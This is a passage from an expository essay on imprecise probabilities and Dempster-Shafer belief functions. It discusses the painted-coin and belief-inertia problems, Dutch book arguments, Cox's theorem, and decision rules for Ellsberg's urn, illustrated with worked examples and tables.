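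Chances also give some support to using sets of probabilities. If we know only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the members of the set have a clear meaning, because they can stand for the chances the evidence leaves open. According to Mahtani, Joyce requires the full range in this case but allows a precise 1/2 if the coin came from a bag in which every biased coin had a partner with the opposite bias. Interpreting the members as possible chances doesn't help with a question like who committed a past crime, where there may be no relevant chance.

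### Unspecific evidence

The other argument for sets of probabilities that Smith discusses is that opinions should match the evidence in kind. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon holds that sharp evidence warrants a sharp attitude and fuzzy evidence a fuzzy one. Smith agrees that opinions should match the evidence but denies that the evidence is fuzzy. Someone with no money is in a simple financial position, because they can't buy anything, and someone with no evidence is in an equally simple position. If a reliable source says that a woman did it and will say no more, the evidence definitely supports "a woman did it" and definitely doesn't single out Anne or Betty.

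This is a good objection to the language that defenders of sets often use, but it is weaker against the sets themselves. Elga (2010) attacks imprecise probabilities from the orthodox side in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, and he already describes the opposing claim as one about "unspecific evidence". The set of all probabilities that give "a woman did it" a value of 1 has an exact membership. Evidence that really is vague is awkward for both models. If the source says that the culprit is "probably" a woman, a mass of 0.7 is as exact as a probability of 0.7.

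Smith adds an example about a parent who hears that someone at the school was caught smoking and tells his daughter that he has reason to believe it was her. The accusation is unfair, which Smith takes to show that the parent's belief that it was her should be 0. But in a school of a thousand pupils, a Bayesian who divided belief equally would give that proposition a probability of one in a thousand, which wouldn't justify an accusation either. The example would distinguish the two views better if the school had two pupils. A fair parent still wouldn't accuse his daughter, but most parents would ask her about it, and a belief of 0 doesn't explain why the size of the school makes a difference.

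### The painted coin

Smith's remaining arguments concern learning and use two cases from the philosopher Roger White. In one, you have no idea whether some proposition p is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, and writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" showing. How confident should you now be that it landed heads?

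If "p" is showing, the coin landed heads exactly when p is true. A member of your set that initially gave p a probability of x gave "p is true and the coin lands heads" a probability of x/2, and "p is false and the coin lands tails" a probability of (1 − x)/2. Those are the only possibilities left, and their probabilities add up to 1/2, so the new probability of heads is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x. Your set contained every x from 0 to 1, so the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to that whole range. This is the same dilation that occurred when the prisoner talked to the jailer.

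Dempster's rule gives a different answer. Because the coin is fair, heads and tails each get a mass of 1/2, with no information about p in either case. When "p" shows, the mass on heads moves to "heads, and p is true", and the mass on tails moves to "tails, and p is false". No mass is eliminated, so heads keeps a belief of 1/2, as Smith wants. But p, which started with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, now also has a belief of 1/2. It would have ended up at 1/2 even if "not p" had shown.

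| Opinion about p before the toss | Heads, after "p" shows | p, after "p" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Every probability from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Vacuous belief function | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns always agree because seeing "p" makes heads and p equivalent. Anyone who started with different opinions about them has to change at least one. Updating the set of probabilities changes the opinion about heads, while using Dempster's rule changes the opinion about p.

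White thinks that seeing the coin should not change your belief in p. Smith disagrees, treating the coin as a kind of testimony. If the friend had written the truth on both sides, you would learn from the toss whether p is true. If the friend had written the truth on one face of a hundred-sided die and the falsehood on the other ninety-nine, you should disbelieve whatever came up to a degree of 0.99. The coin falls between these cases, so on Smith's account seeing "p" amounts to hearing that p from a source that is right half the time.

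With the die, "p" shows once in a hundred throws if p is true and ninety-nine times in a hundred if it is false, so seeing "p" is strong evidence against p. With the coin, which is the midpoint, "p" shows half the time whether p is true or false, so seeing it can't favour p or its negation. It also shouldn't replace ignorance with a definite 1/2. Aitchison objected to a similar effect of drawing an amber ball in Dempster's model.

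This is clearer if no friend is involved. Suppose you write "p" on the heads side of a coin and "not p" on the tails side, then toss it. Whether or not p is true, the coin has a 50% chance of showing the truth. When "p" comes up, you have a report that p with a 50% chance of being true, which is how Smith describes the painted coin. But nobody would say that your toss was evidence about p. Dempster's rule also treats it as uninformative, leaving p with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. The rule gives the two games different results even though each face is equally probable in both, whether or not p is true. The results differ because the analyst assigns the known masses of 1/2 to the coin's being right and its being wrong in the painted game, but to the two inscriptions in yours.

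Joyce defends the spread by arguing that the face showing is relevant to heads, though you don't know in which direction. Seeing "p" would prove that the coin landed heads if you were sure of p, and tails if you were sure that p was false. Smith objects that this explains how the model reaches its result, not why the result is right. He says that for someone with no evidence about p, the face is not evidence about heads. But the equivalence of heads and p doesn't depend on any model of belief. Even Dempster's rule gives heads a probability of 0.9 if p started with a precise probability of 0.9, and 0.1 if p started at 0.1. Joyce gives up the 1/2 because of a connection whose direction is unknown, which Smith treats as no connection.

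White also objects that it is odd to start with a probability of 1/2 for heads when we can foresee that it will spread to the range from 0 to 1 whichever face shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the two possible later opinions differ, even though they have the same range. A member of the set that gives p probability x will give heads probability x after "p" shows and 1 − x after "not p" shows, and these average 1/2.

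Smith's answer is open to the same complaint, and no such reply is available. Belief in p is 0 now but will be 1/2 whichever face shows, so the current belief isn't the average of the possible later ones. If knowing this is a reason to raise belief in p to 1/2 now, the result is an equal division of belief between p and not-p, which belief functions were supposed to make unnecessary.

The spread is still hard to accept, because a glance at a painted coin leaves you with no view about a fair toss. According to the encyclopedia, examples like this undermine, at least to some extent, I. J. Good's result that new information has positive expected value. White and Joyce have the stronger argument, though, about what the toss shows about p.

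### A test that teaches nothing

Belief inertia is a worse problem for sets of probabilities. Suppose a test tube contains either chemical X or chemical Y, and nobody knows how common either is or how the tube was filled. A test has a 90% chance of reporting correctly, whichever chemical is there, and it reports "X". White asks how confident we should be that the report is accurate and answers, "Obviously 90%."

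Someone who gave X a probability of x before the test should give it 0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)) afterwards.

| Probability of X before | Probability of X after the report "X" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 |

Every member between 0 and 1 moves up, but the set as a whole still covers everything from 0 to 1. Even without the two extreme members, the range never gets any narrower, because however many tests the person runs, some members started low enough to still be near 0. For example, a member that started at about one in 3.5 billion has only reached 1/2 after ten independent reports of "X".

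Smith represents the report by a mass of 0.9 on X and 0.1 on the whole frame. Combining this with the vacuous belief function, which represents total ignorance, by Dempster's rule leaves the report's masses unchanged, so belief in X rises from 0 to 0.9. He calls inertia a "devastating objection" to sets of probabilities as a model of opinions that respond to evidence.

Levi knew about the problem by 1980, and it didn't trouble Walley. He thought that a completely uninformative starting point is a trivial model that nobody should expect to be useful, and that one can learn perfectly well starting from a nearly uninformative set. The next table shows the case where the errors of repeated tests are independent and every report is "X".

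| Range for X at the start | Lowest value after one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

It is hard to justify choosing 0.05 over 0.01, yet the choice makes a large difference after one or two reports. Joyce himself thinks that any range narrower than the full one means "acting as if you have evidence that you do not actually possess". Smith therefore presents a dilemma in which the set either starts with the full range, which evidence never narrows, or starts with a narrower range that the evidence doesn't warrant.

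Some defenders of sets accept the second option. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that the full range is never the right response to having no evidence, partly because it prevents learning in cases like this. Rinard suspects that no formal representation of belief can be both fully accurate and maximally specific. If so, any exact endpoint misdescribes the person a little. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise opinions. These replies show that representing opinions with sets doesn't in general prevent learning. But accepting them means giving up part of the appeal of sets, the claim that a set can represent complete ignorance and still allow learning by conditioning.

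The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions the possibility of discarding members that made the evidence very improbable. A member that gives X a probability of x gives the report "X" a probability of 0.1 + 0.8x, which is at most 0.9. If we discard every member that gave the report less than half of that maximum, the remaining members initially gave X a probability of about 0.44 or more, and their range after the report is 0.875 to 1. But the range depends on the cut-off. Discarding only members below a fifth of the maximum gives a range from 0.5 to 1. The encyclopedia says that the idea needs more work.

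### Where the other 0.1 belongs

Smith's own masses don't quite fit the test. When a test with two possible results wrongly reports "X", the tube contains Y. By the reasoning Smith applied to the syndicate's coin, the remaining 0.1 should go to Y. But he leaves it on the whole frame, as he did for the recording, where a failure did leave the question open.

A test can be right 90% of the time in more than one way, and Dempster's construction treats these ways differently. The test might give the wrong answer one time in ten. Or it might work 80% of the time and otherwise print "X" or "Y" at random, which makes it right by luck another 10% of the time. In the second case, the report "X" has a chance of 0.8 of coming from a working test and 0.1 of being a random "X". Since the test didn't print a random "Y", we divide both chances by 0.9.

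| What happens when the test fails | Mass on X | Mass on Y | Mass on the frame | X, if one tube in 100 contains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives the wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| It prints an answer at random | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.083 |
| It always prints "X" (Smith's masses) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.092 |

Smith's masses describe a test that never misses X and wrongly reports X for a tenth of the tubes that contain Y, which isn't the test White described. The numerical difference is small. The middle row may be the most attractive for a defender of belief functions, because it gives about the confidence that White thinks obvious and Shafer's likelihood method gives the same masses. Applied to the painted coin, both approaches also leave the assessment of p unchanged, because a test that is right half the time could be producing all its results at random. But heads is equivalent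 to p once "p" is showing, so this treatment gives up the fixed 1/2 for heads and ends with Joyce's spread.

### What licenses 0.9?

The last column of the table shows the effect of learning how common the chemicals are. Suppose 10 tubes in every 1,000 contain X. The test will report "X" for 9 of those, and also for 99 of the 990 tubes that contain Y. Only 9 of the 108 reports of "X" are correct, so the probability of X given such a report is about 0.08. Dempster's rule gives the same answer when it combines this base rate with the masses in either of the first two rows, so defenders of belief functions don't make a mistake here if they know the base rate.

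A Bayesian gets 0.9 from the report only if X and Y started out equally probable. If the base rate for X is below one in ten, a report of "X" is more likely to be wrong than right, and the person with the vacuous belief function has no evidence against such a base rate. It is unclear, then, what entitles them to 0.9. Smith says that nothing in the evidence favours a probability of 1/2 for X, yet he recommends the belief that a starting probability of 1/2 would produce.

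His best answer is that the 0.9 comes from the test, not from an assumption about the tubes. Before anyone reads the result, it has a 0.9 chance of being correct, whatever the tube contains. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, identifies the step that keeps this probability at 0.9 after the result is read. Unlike a Bayesian model, a belief function doesn't condition on parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. Without a base rate, a report of "X" rather than "Y" has no definite probability. So the method uses the report to work out what follows if the test is right, but not to change the probability that the test is right.

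There is a good case for a laboratory that acts on every report to trust each one to a degree of 0.9. In the batch of 1,000 tubes, the test is right about 9 of the 108 it labels "X" and 891 of the 892 it labels "Y", or 900 in total. Such a laboratory will be right nine times in ten with any mixture of tubes. But someone holding an "X" report wants to know how accurate "X" reports are, and depending on the mixture, they may be right 8% of the time or 99% of the time. Keeping 0.9 means judging that the content of the report has no bearing on its accuracy, as Fisher judged that reading a scale had no bearing on the distribution of its errors. That judgement is reasonable when there is no more reason to expect one chemical than the other, but it fails as soon as there is any indication that one of them is rare.

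## Bets, decisions and the case for additive degrees of belief

A laboratory that trusts each report to a degree of 0.9 will eventually have to act on one, and acting on an uncertain report is a kind of bet. The best-known argument for additive degrees of belief, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns bets. It is called the Dutch book argument, after a set of bets that makes one side lose whatever happens.

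### The Dutch book argument

A ticket on A pays £1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. In the version that Denœux gives, you have to name a price for the ticket before you know whether you will be the buyer or the seller. The argument has four premises:

1. Your degree of belief in A is the price you name for a ticket on A.
2. You are willing to buy the ticket at that price, and equally willing to sell it.
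3. If you would accept each of several bets, you would accept them all together.
4. A rational person does not accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that your price for a £1 ticket on "A or B" is less than the sum of your prices for tickets on A and on B. An opponent sells you tickets on A and on B and buys a ticket on "A or B" from you. You pay more than you receive, and the tickets cancel, because whenever you collect £1 you also owe £1. If your price for "A or B" is more than the sum, the opponent makes the opposite trades, so you can avoid a sure loss only if your prices are additive.

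In Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, the belief is 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for "black or yellow". If you used these beliefs as your prices for both buying and selling £1 bets, an opponent could get bets on black and on yellow from you for nothing and sell you one on "black or yellow" for 67p. You would lose 67p whichever ball was drawn.

A user of belief functions rejects premise 2. Like Walley's bettor, they would pay at most Bel(A) for a ticket on A and sell one for no less than Pl(A). The two prices are consistent because selling a ticket on A for 67p is the same as buying one on ¬A for 33p. Either way, you gain 67p if A is false and lose 33p if it is true. In the urn example, the opponent must now pay you 67p each for the tickets on black and yellow, so the book no longer guarantees you a loss.

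Kerkvliet and Meester prove that additivity depends on the premise that buying and selling prices are equal. If A and B are mutually exclusive, a coherent bettor's buying price for "A or B" is at least the sum of the buying prices for A and B, and the selling price is at most the sum of their selling prices. When buying and selling prices are equal, the price of "A or B" must therefore equal the sum. When they can differ, coherence still rules out a sure loss but allows many non-additive prices.

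A Bayesian can defend premise 2 as a way of measuring belief. If you don't know which side of the bet you will be on, you have a reason to name an honest price. But requiring a single price may itself produce the number, as when someone says 50p for a bet on an unexamined coin because they have no better answer.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox argued for probabilities in 1946 without mentioning bets. Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, sets out the two main assumptions. Each degree of belief in one proposition given another is a real number, and:

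- Belief in ¬A given C is a function of belief in A given C.
- Belief in "A and B" given C is a function of belief in A given C and belief in B given "A and C".

Cox's theorem assumes that your degree of belief in a statement's negation is a function of your degree of belief in the statement. It also assumes that your degree of belief in two statements together is a function of your degree of belief in the first and your degree of belief in the second given the first. For probabilities, the first function is subtraction from 1 and the second is multiplication. Cox illustrated the second assumption with a runner. How strongly you believe that she can run to a distant point and back depends on how strongly you believe that she can get there, and that she can return once she has. With some further assumptions, it follows that degrees of belief either are probabilities or can be rescaled into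 them.

Belief functions violate the first assumption. In the urn, "red" and "red or yellow" both have a belief of 1/3, but their negations have beliefs of 2/3 and 0, and no function can map 1/3 to both values. Plausibility functions violate it too, since "black" and "black or yellow" both have a plausibility of 2/3, while their negations have plausibilities of 1 and 1/3.

The second assumption is less of a problem because, under Dempster's conditioning, the plausibility of "A and B" given C is the plausibility of A given C times the plausibility of B given "A and C", just as for probabilities. So the dispute is about negation. Denœux objects that if a degree of belief measures support, a lack of support for A leaves open whether there is any support for ¬A. Bel(A) and Pl(A) do satisfy a version of Cox's negation assumption as a pair, because together they determine both numbers for ¬A. The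 single-number version is therefore convincing mainly to people who already think that one number is enough.

Halpern finds both assumptions very reasonable for anyone who accepts that belief is a single real number, though he calls that a strong assumption. He also showed that the two assumptions don't imply Cox's conclusion. He constructed degrees of belief on a finite frame that satisfy both, with subtraction from 1 for negation and a smooth function F for conjunction, but no change of scale turns these degrees of belief into probabilities.

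The gap is in a step where Cox needs F(x, F(y, z)) to equal F(F(x, y), z). In a chain of four propositions, each of which implies the one before it, we can calculate the belief in the last given the first in two ways, and the results must agree. This proves the equation only when x, y and z are degrees of belief along some such chain, and a finite frame has only finitely many chains. Cox assumed the equation for all numbers. The mathematician Jeff Paris repaired the proof by assuming that, for any three numbers from 0 to 1, some chain has beliefs as close to them as we like, which requires an infinite frame.

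Bayesians can also add irrelevant propositions to a finite frame, such as the results of tossing a fair coin many times. Halpern agrees that the theorem then holds if the larger frame meets all the assumptions, but objects that this requires people to have beliefs about events they never wanted to consider. For a Bayesian this is a minor requirement. The counterexample also gives no direct support to belief functions, because it satisfies the assumption about negation that they violate.

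### Tickets that pay only on proof

Letting buying and selling prices differ allows belief functions but doesn't require them, since Walley's buying prices need not be totally monotone. The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray, and later Paris, identified a kind of bet for which belief functions are exactly the coherent prices. In this bet, a ticket on A pays £1 only if what the bettors finally learn establishes A. If they never learn enough to settle whether A is true, tickets on A and on ¬A both pay nothing.

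Suppose a laboratory is about to test blood from a crime scene. There is a 0.7 chance that the test will establish that the killer is male, and a 0.3 chance that the sample will be too degraded to show anything.

| Ticket | Test works | Sample degraded | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | £1 | 0 | 70p |
| Female | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Male or female | £1 | £1 | £1 |

The killer must be male or female, but the first two prices add up to only 70p because neither ticket pays if the sample is degraded.

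The general result follows from the ordinary Dutch book argument. Let E be the set of answers that the final evidence leaves open. A ticket on A is then an ordinary bet that E will lie inside A. That argument shows that prices for such bets are safe only if they come from a precise probability m(E) for each possible E. The price of a ticket on A is then the sum of m(E) over all E ⊆ A, which is Bel(A).

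The same bets give a reason to accept the inequality for three propositions. Suppose you will learn the result of a football match from a torn newspaper. You price tickets by the capacity v: nothing for a ticket on any single result (win, draw or loss), 50p for a ticket on any two, and £1 for a ticket on all three. An opponent sells you the three tickets on pairs of results for £1.50. You sell the opponent the ticket on all three for £1 and give away the tickets on single results, which leaves you 50p down.

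| What the newspaper shows | You collect | You owe | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact result | £2 | £2 | 50p |
| Only that one result did not happen | £1 | £1 | 50p |
| Nothing | 0 | £1 | £1.50 |

Ordinary tickets, which pay according to the actual result, would not expose you in this way if v gave only your buying prices.

This argument has two limits. First, it brings back premise 2 for bets about what the bettors will learn, so anyone who rejects precise probabilities in general has to explain why the probabilities for these bets should be precise. Second, most decisions depend on whether a proposition is true rather than on whether anybody will prove it, as Pearl's engineer example showed.

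Kerkvliet and Meester argue for belief functions as buying prices for ordinary tickets. The simplest version of their condition, in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, compares two collections of tickets for someone who knows only that the true answer lies in some set S. If, for every non-empty S, the first collection has at least as many tickets that are certain to pay as the second, the first should cost at least as much. Prices meet this condition and assign £1 to the whole frame exactly when they form a belief function.

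If we made the comparison only for sets S with a single answer, we would get precise probabilities. A ticket on heads and a ticket on tails together pay £1 however the coin lands, just like a ticket on "heads or tails", so the totals would have to match. But to someone who knows only that the coin will land one way or the other, neither of the two tickets is certain to pay. Kerkvliet and Meester therefore allow prices of 0, 0 and £1. (Their first proof relies on the mistaken claim that the two-proposition inequality is enough. Their later one derives all the inequalities.)

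The condition is less compelling than the avoidance of a sure loss. It rules out the capacity v because it requires a ticket on all three results plus one on each single result to cost at least as much as the three tickets on pairs, even though each collection pays exactly £2 once everybody knows the score. Someone who violates the condition can lose money for certain if the tickets pay only on proof, but not if they pay on the truth, and Kerkvliet and Meester rely on the idea that a rational buyer should compare guaranteed payments.

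### Prices that nobody can beat

*A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* interprets the numbers without requiring anybody to offer a bet. (Cuzzolin credits this interpretation to Dubucs and Shafer, but the paper names only Shafer.) Following the French mathematician Jean Ville, it treats a stated probability as a prediction that no strategy of betting at the corresponding prices will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. If the prices come from a precise probability, a strategy that risks £1 has at most a 1% chance of ending with £100 or more. A single bet at ordinary odds can't test such a prediction, so a judgement about one murder has to belong to an imagined series of similar judgements.

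For belief functions, the prediction covers only one side of the bet. Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence implies A. An ordinary ticket on A pays whenever the evidence implies A, and may pay at other times. So someone who keeps selling these tickets for Bel(A) should not get rich, but someone who keeps buying them might. Shafer reverses the two sides in his paper, writing that buying at Bel(A) will not multiply the capital. That cannot be right for the vacuous belief function, which prices a ticket on heads at 0, because a buyer could get tickets free and win whenever a coin landed heads.

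Shafer argues that this reading can justify Dempster's rule, while reading degrees of belief as offers to bet at the stated odds cannot. Under Ville's principle, judging one item of evidence irrelevant to another means judging that learning the first wouldn't help anyone beat the prices. But the principle tests degrees of belief over many cases and doesn't determine which of two bets a person should choose.

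### Lower expected utility and Ellsberg's urn

Choosing requires a value for each option. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and for small sums we can use money instead. We find the lower expected utility of an option by taking the worst outcome within each focal set, multiplying its utility by the set's mass, and adding up the results. Using the best outcomes gives the upper expected utility. For a ticket that pays £1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, these are Bel(A) and Pl(A) in pounds.

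In *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, Strat (1989) uses a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors. Four show $1, two show $5, two show $10 and one shows $20. The last sector is hidden but contains one of these four amounts. The player wins whatever amount comes up.

| Assumption about the hidden sector | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| It contains $1 | $5.50 |
| It resembles the visible sectors | $6.00 |
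| Each of the four amounts is equally probable | $6.30 |
| It contains $20 | $7.40 |

At $5 a spin, the game is worth playing on any of these assumptions. At $6, the answer depends on which assumption we use. Strat suggests estimating the probability ρ that the hidden amount is the one the player would have chosen, which makes a spin worth 5.50 + 1.90ρ dollars. Since the carnival hawker probably hid the sector, Strat recommends setting ρ to 0.

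Lower expected utility is also the lowest expected utility under any compatible probability, so it gives a kind of guarantee. In an example from *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, someone tosses a fair coin and, with probability 0.2, gets the chance to change the result. Heads then has a belief of 0.4. Over a long series of independent rounds, a player who pays slightly less than 40p for each ticket on heads can count on not losing. At 45p, the player would lose steadily against someone who always changed heads to tails.

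In Ellsberg's experiment, people choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and one on "black or yellow". Most prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. No precise probability can explain both preferences. The first implies that red is more probable than black. Yellow wins with either bet in the second choice, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is more probable than red.

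The table also includes the pignistic probability (from the Latin *pignus*, a bet), which divides each mass equally among the members of its focal set. The mass of 2/3 on "black or yellow" therefore gives each of these colours 1/3.

| Bet | Lower value | Upper value | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

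Ranking the bets by their lower values gives the common preferences in Ellsberg's problem, ranking them by their upper values reverses both preferences, and ranking them by their pignistic values makes each pair equal. A weighted average of the lower and upper values, with weight α on the lower, gives the common preferences whenever α is above 1/2, so a person can have them without being completely pessimistic.

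These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that a payoff two bets have in common should not affect the choice between them. Here, adding a prize for yellow to both bets reverses the preference. Jaffray and Peter Wakker defend a weaker principle, which Denœux describes. It applies only if no focal set lies partly inside and partly outside the event on which the payoffs agree. Yellow doesn't meet this condition, because it shares a focal set with black.

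Lower expected utility matches Ellsberg's results, which supports it as a description of how people choose, and economists still use it that way. In *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) use the rule to represent the preferences of players who agree on how to share their gains before they know how large the gains will be.

As advice, choosing the option with the highest lower expected value can be far too cautious. A person with the vacuous belief function about a coin who follows it would take a certain penny over a ticket that pays £100 on heads. The ticket's lower value of 0 is correct as a guaranteed minimum, but few people would think the ticket worth less than a penny. Using a weighted average of the lower and upper values avoids this, but the evidence about the coin doesn't determine the weight α, so somebody has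 to choose it.

### Smets's two levels

Smets separates holding beliefs from betting. At what he calls the credal level, a belief function represents a person's beliefs. When the person has to decide, they convert the belief function into the pignistic probability and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Smets accepts that rational bets require a precise probability, but denies that this probability represents what the person believes.

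His argument for splitting masses equally starts with a choice of which drink to buy. A fair coin will decide which of two friends visits you tonight, and you can buy only one of coke, wine and beer. You know the first friend will want wine or beer, but you have no idea what the second will want.

- If you convert your beliefs about each friend separately, wine gets 1/2 for the first friend and 1/3 for the second. The average is 5/12.
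- If you average the beliefs first, you have a mass of 1/2 on {wine, beer} and 1/2 on all three drinks. Converting this gives wine 1/4 + 1/6, which is also 5/12.

Smets requires that converting a weighted average of mass functions into a probability function give the same result as converting each one first and then averaging with the same weights. Every mass function is a weighted average of functions that put all their mass on one set, so only those simple functions still need a conversion rule. He also requires that renaming the possible answers make no difference and that impossible answers get probability 0. Together, these requirements mean that the mass on each set must be divided equally among the answers in it.

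The argument shows how to convert a belief function into a probability if we have to. It gives no independent reason to do so, because lower expected utility also passes the averaging test. If we average two mass functions, an option's lower expected utility under the result is the average of its lower expected utilities under the two.

Equal division also makes the result depend again on how we list the alternatives. Denœux gives the example of an investor who can buy an apartment building or an office building and knows nothing about future economic conditions. The apartments will earn €50,000 in good conditions and €30,000 in poor ones. The offices will earn €100,000 in good conditions but lose €40,000 in poor ones. If the two conditions are equally probable, the apartments are the better choice, with an average of €40,000 against €30,000. If we split "good conditions" according to whether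 there is life on Mars and treat the three resulting cases as equally probable, the offices become the better choice, with an average of about €53,000 against €43,000.

Smets answers that the pignistic probability depends on a betting frame, which distinguishes two possibilities only if a person could place different stakes on them. Each building earns the same whether or not there is life on Mars, so those cases count as one, and describing them separately doesn't affect the choice. But if the investor can also buy a ticket that pays only if conditions are good and there is life on Mars, the betting frame must separate the two cases. The offices then become better than the apartments, so an option can affect the choice even if the investor has no interest in it.

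Smets openly accepts this kind of dependence. In his example, a guard at a power plant knows only that circuit C is in one of two states and circuit D in one of three. The pignistic probability is 1/2 for the first state of C and 1/3 for the first state of D. The guard then reads in the manual that C is in its first state exactly when D is. The belief that each circuit is in its first state remains 0. Smets also leaves the pignistic probabilities at 1/2 and 1/3, arguing that they belong to different betting frames.

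That is consistent for beliefs, but the guard can't use both numbers as prices at once. An opponent could buy a ticket on the first state of D from the guard for 33p and sell the guard one on the first state of C for 50p. The tickets would cancel and leave the guard 17p poorer. Smets can prevent this by using a single betting frame whenever both tickets are on sale, but the guard's price for the same proposition then depends on which other bets are available. A Bayesian would object that this is odd for a price that is supposed to reflect the evidence.

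### When a colour is ruled out

Lower expected utility has a different problem when people learn something before they choose. For example, before you bet on the urn, somebody might offer to look at the ball and tell you for free whether it is yellow.

If yellow is ruled out, the generalised Bayes rule gives red a belief of 1/3 and black a belief of 0. Dempster's conditioning gives red 1/3 and black 2/3, because it moves the mass on "black or yellow" to black.

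| Choice of bets | Preferred now | After "not yellow", generalised Bayes rule | After "not yellow", Dempster's conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, or black | Red | Red | Black |
| "Red or yellow", or "black or yellow" | "Black or yellow" | "Red or yellow" | "Black or yellow" |

Each rule reverses one of the two preferences. In the second choice, you initially prefer "black or yellow", which has a lower value of 67p for a £1 ticket. If you let the person look first, either ticket wins if the ball is yellow, and the generalised Bayes rule leads you to choose "red or yellow" if it isn't. Accepting the information is therefore equivalent to holding a "red or yellow" ticket, which you initially value at only 33p. You would turn down the free information, and would even pay up to 33p to avoid it. Dempster's conditioning has the same effect on the choice between red and black.

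A different updating rule can't repair both cases. Once you know that the ball isn't yellow, the prize for yellow can't affect what you win, so the two choices are the same, yet you started with opposite preferences in them. You could keep to your original plan, but you would then be choosing a bet that now looks worse. A Bayesian doesn't face this problem, because conditioning a precise probability never reverses a plan in this way. Anyone who thinks that Ellsberg's preferences are rational has to accept either reversing a plan or choosing a bet that looks worse at the time.

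Smets's method has trouble with the same information. It starts by giving each colour a probability of 1/3. If the ball isn't yellow, Dempster's conditioning gives black 2/3, and converting the result for betting leaves that number unchanged. An opponent can exploit the two sets of prices:

1. You sell the opponent a £1 ticket on black for 33p, and a ticket that pays 67p on yellow for 22p.
2. If the ball is yellow, you pay out 67p.
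3. If it isn't, you now value a £1 ticket on black at 67p. You buy one from the opponent at that price, and it cancels the one you sold.

Either way you lose 11p. Smets introduced precise probabilities for betting because he thought choices made without them would be irrational, but they protect you from a sure loss only when the bets are all made at one time. You could avoid the loss by conditioning the original pignistic probability by Bayes's theorem, which gives black 1/2 after "not yellow", but your later bets would then no longer follow from your updated belief function.
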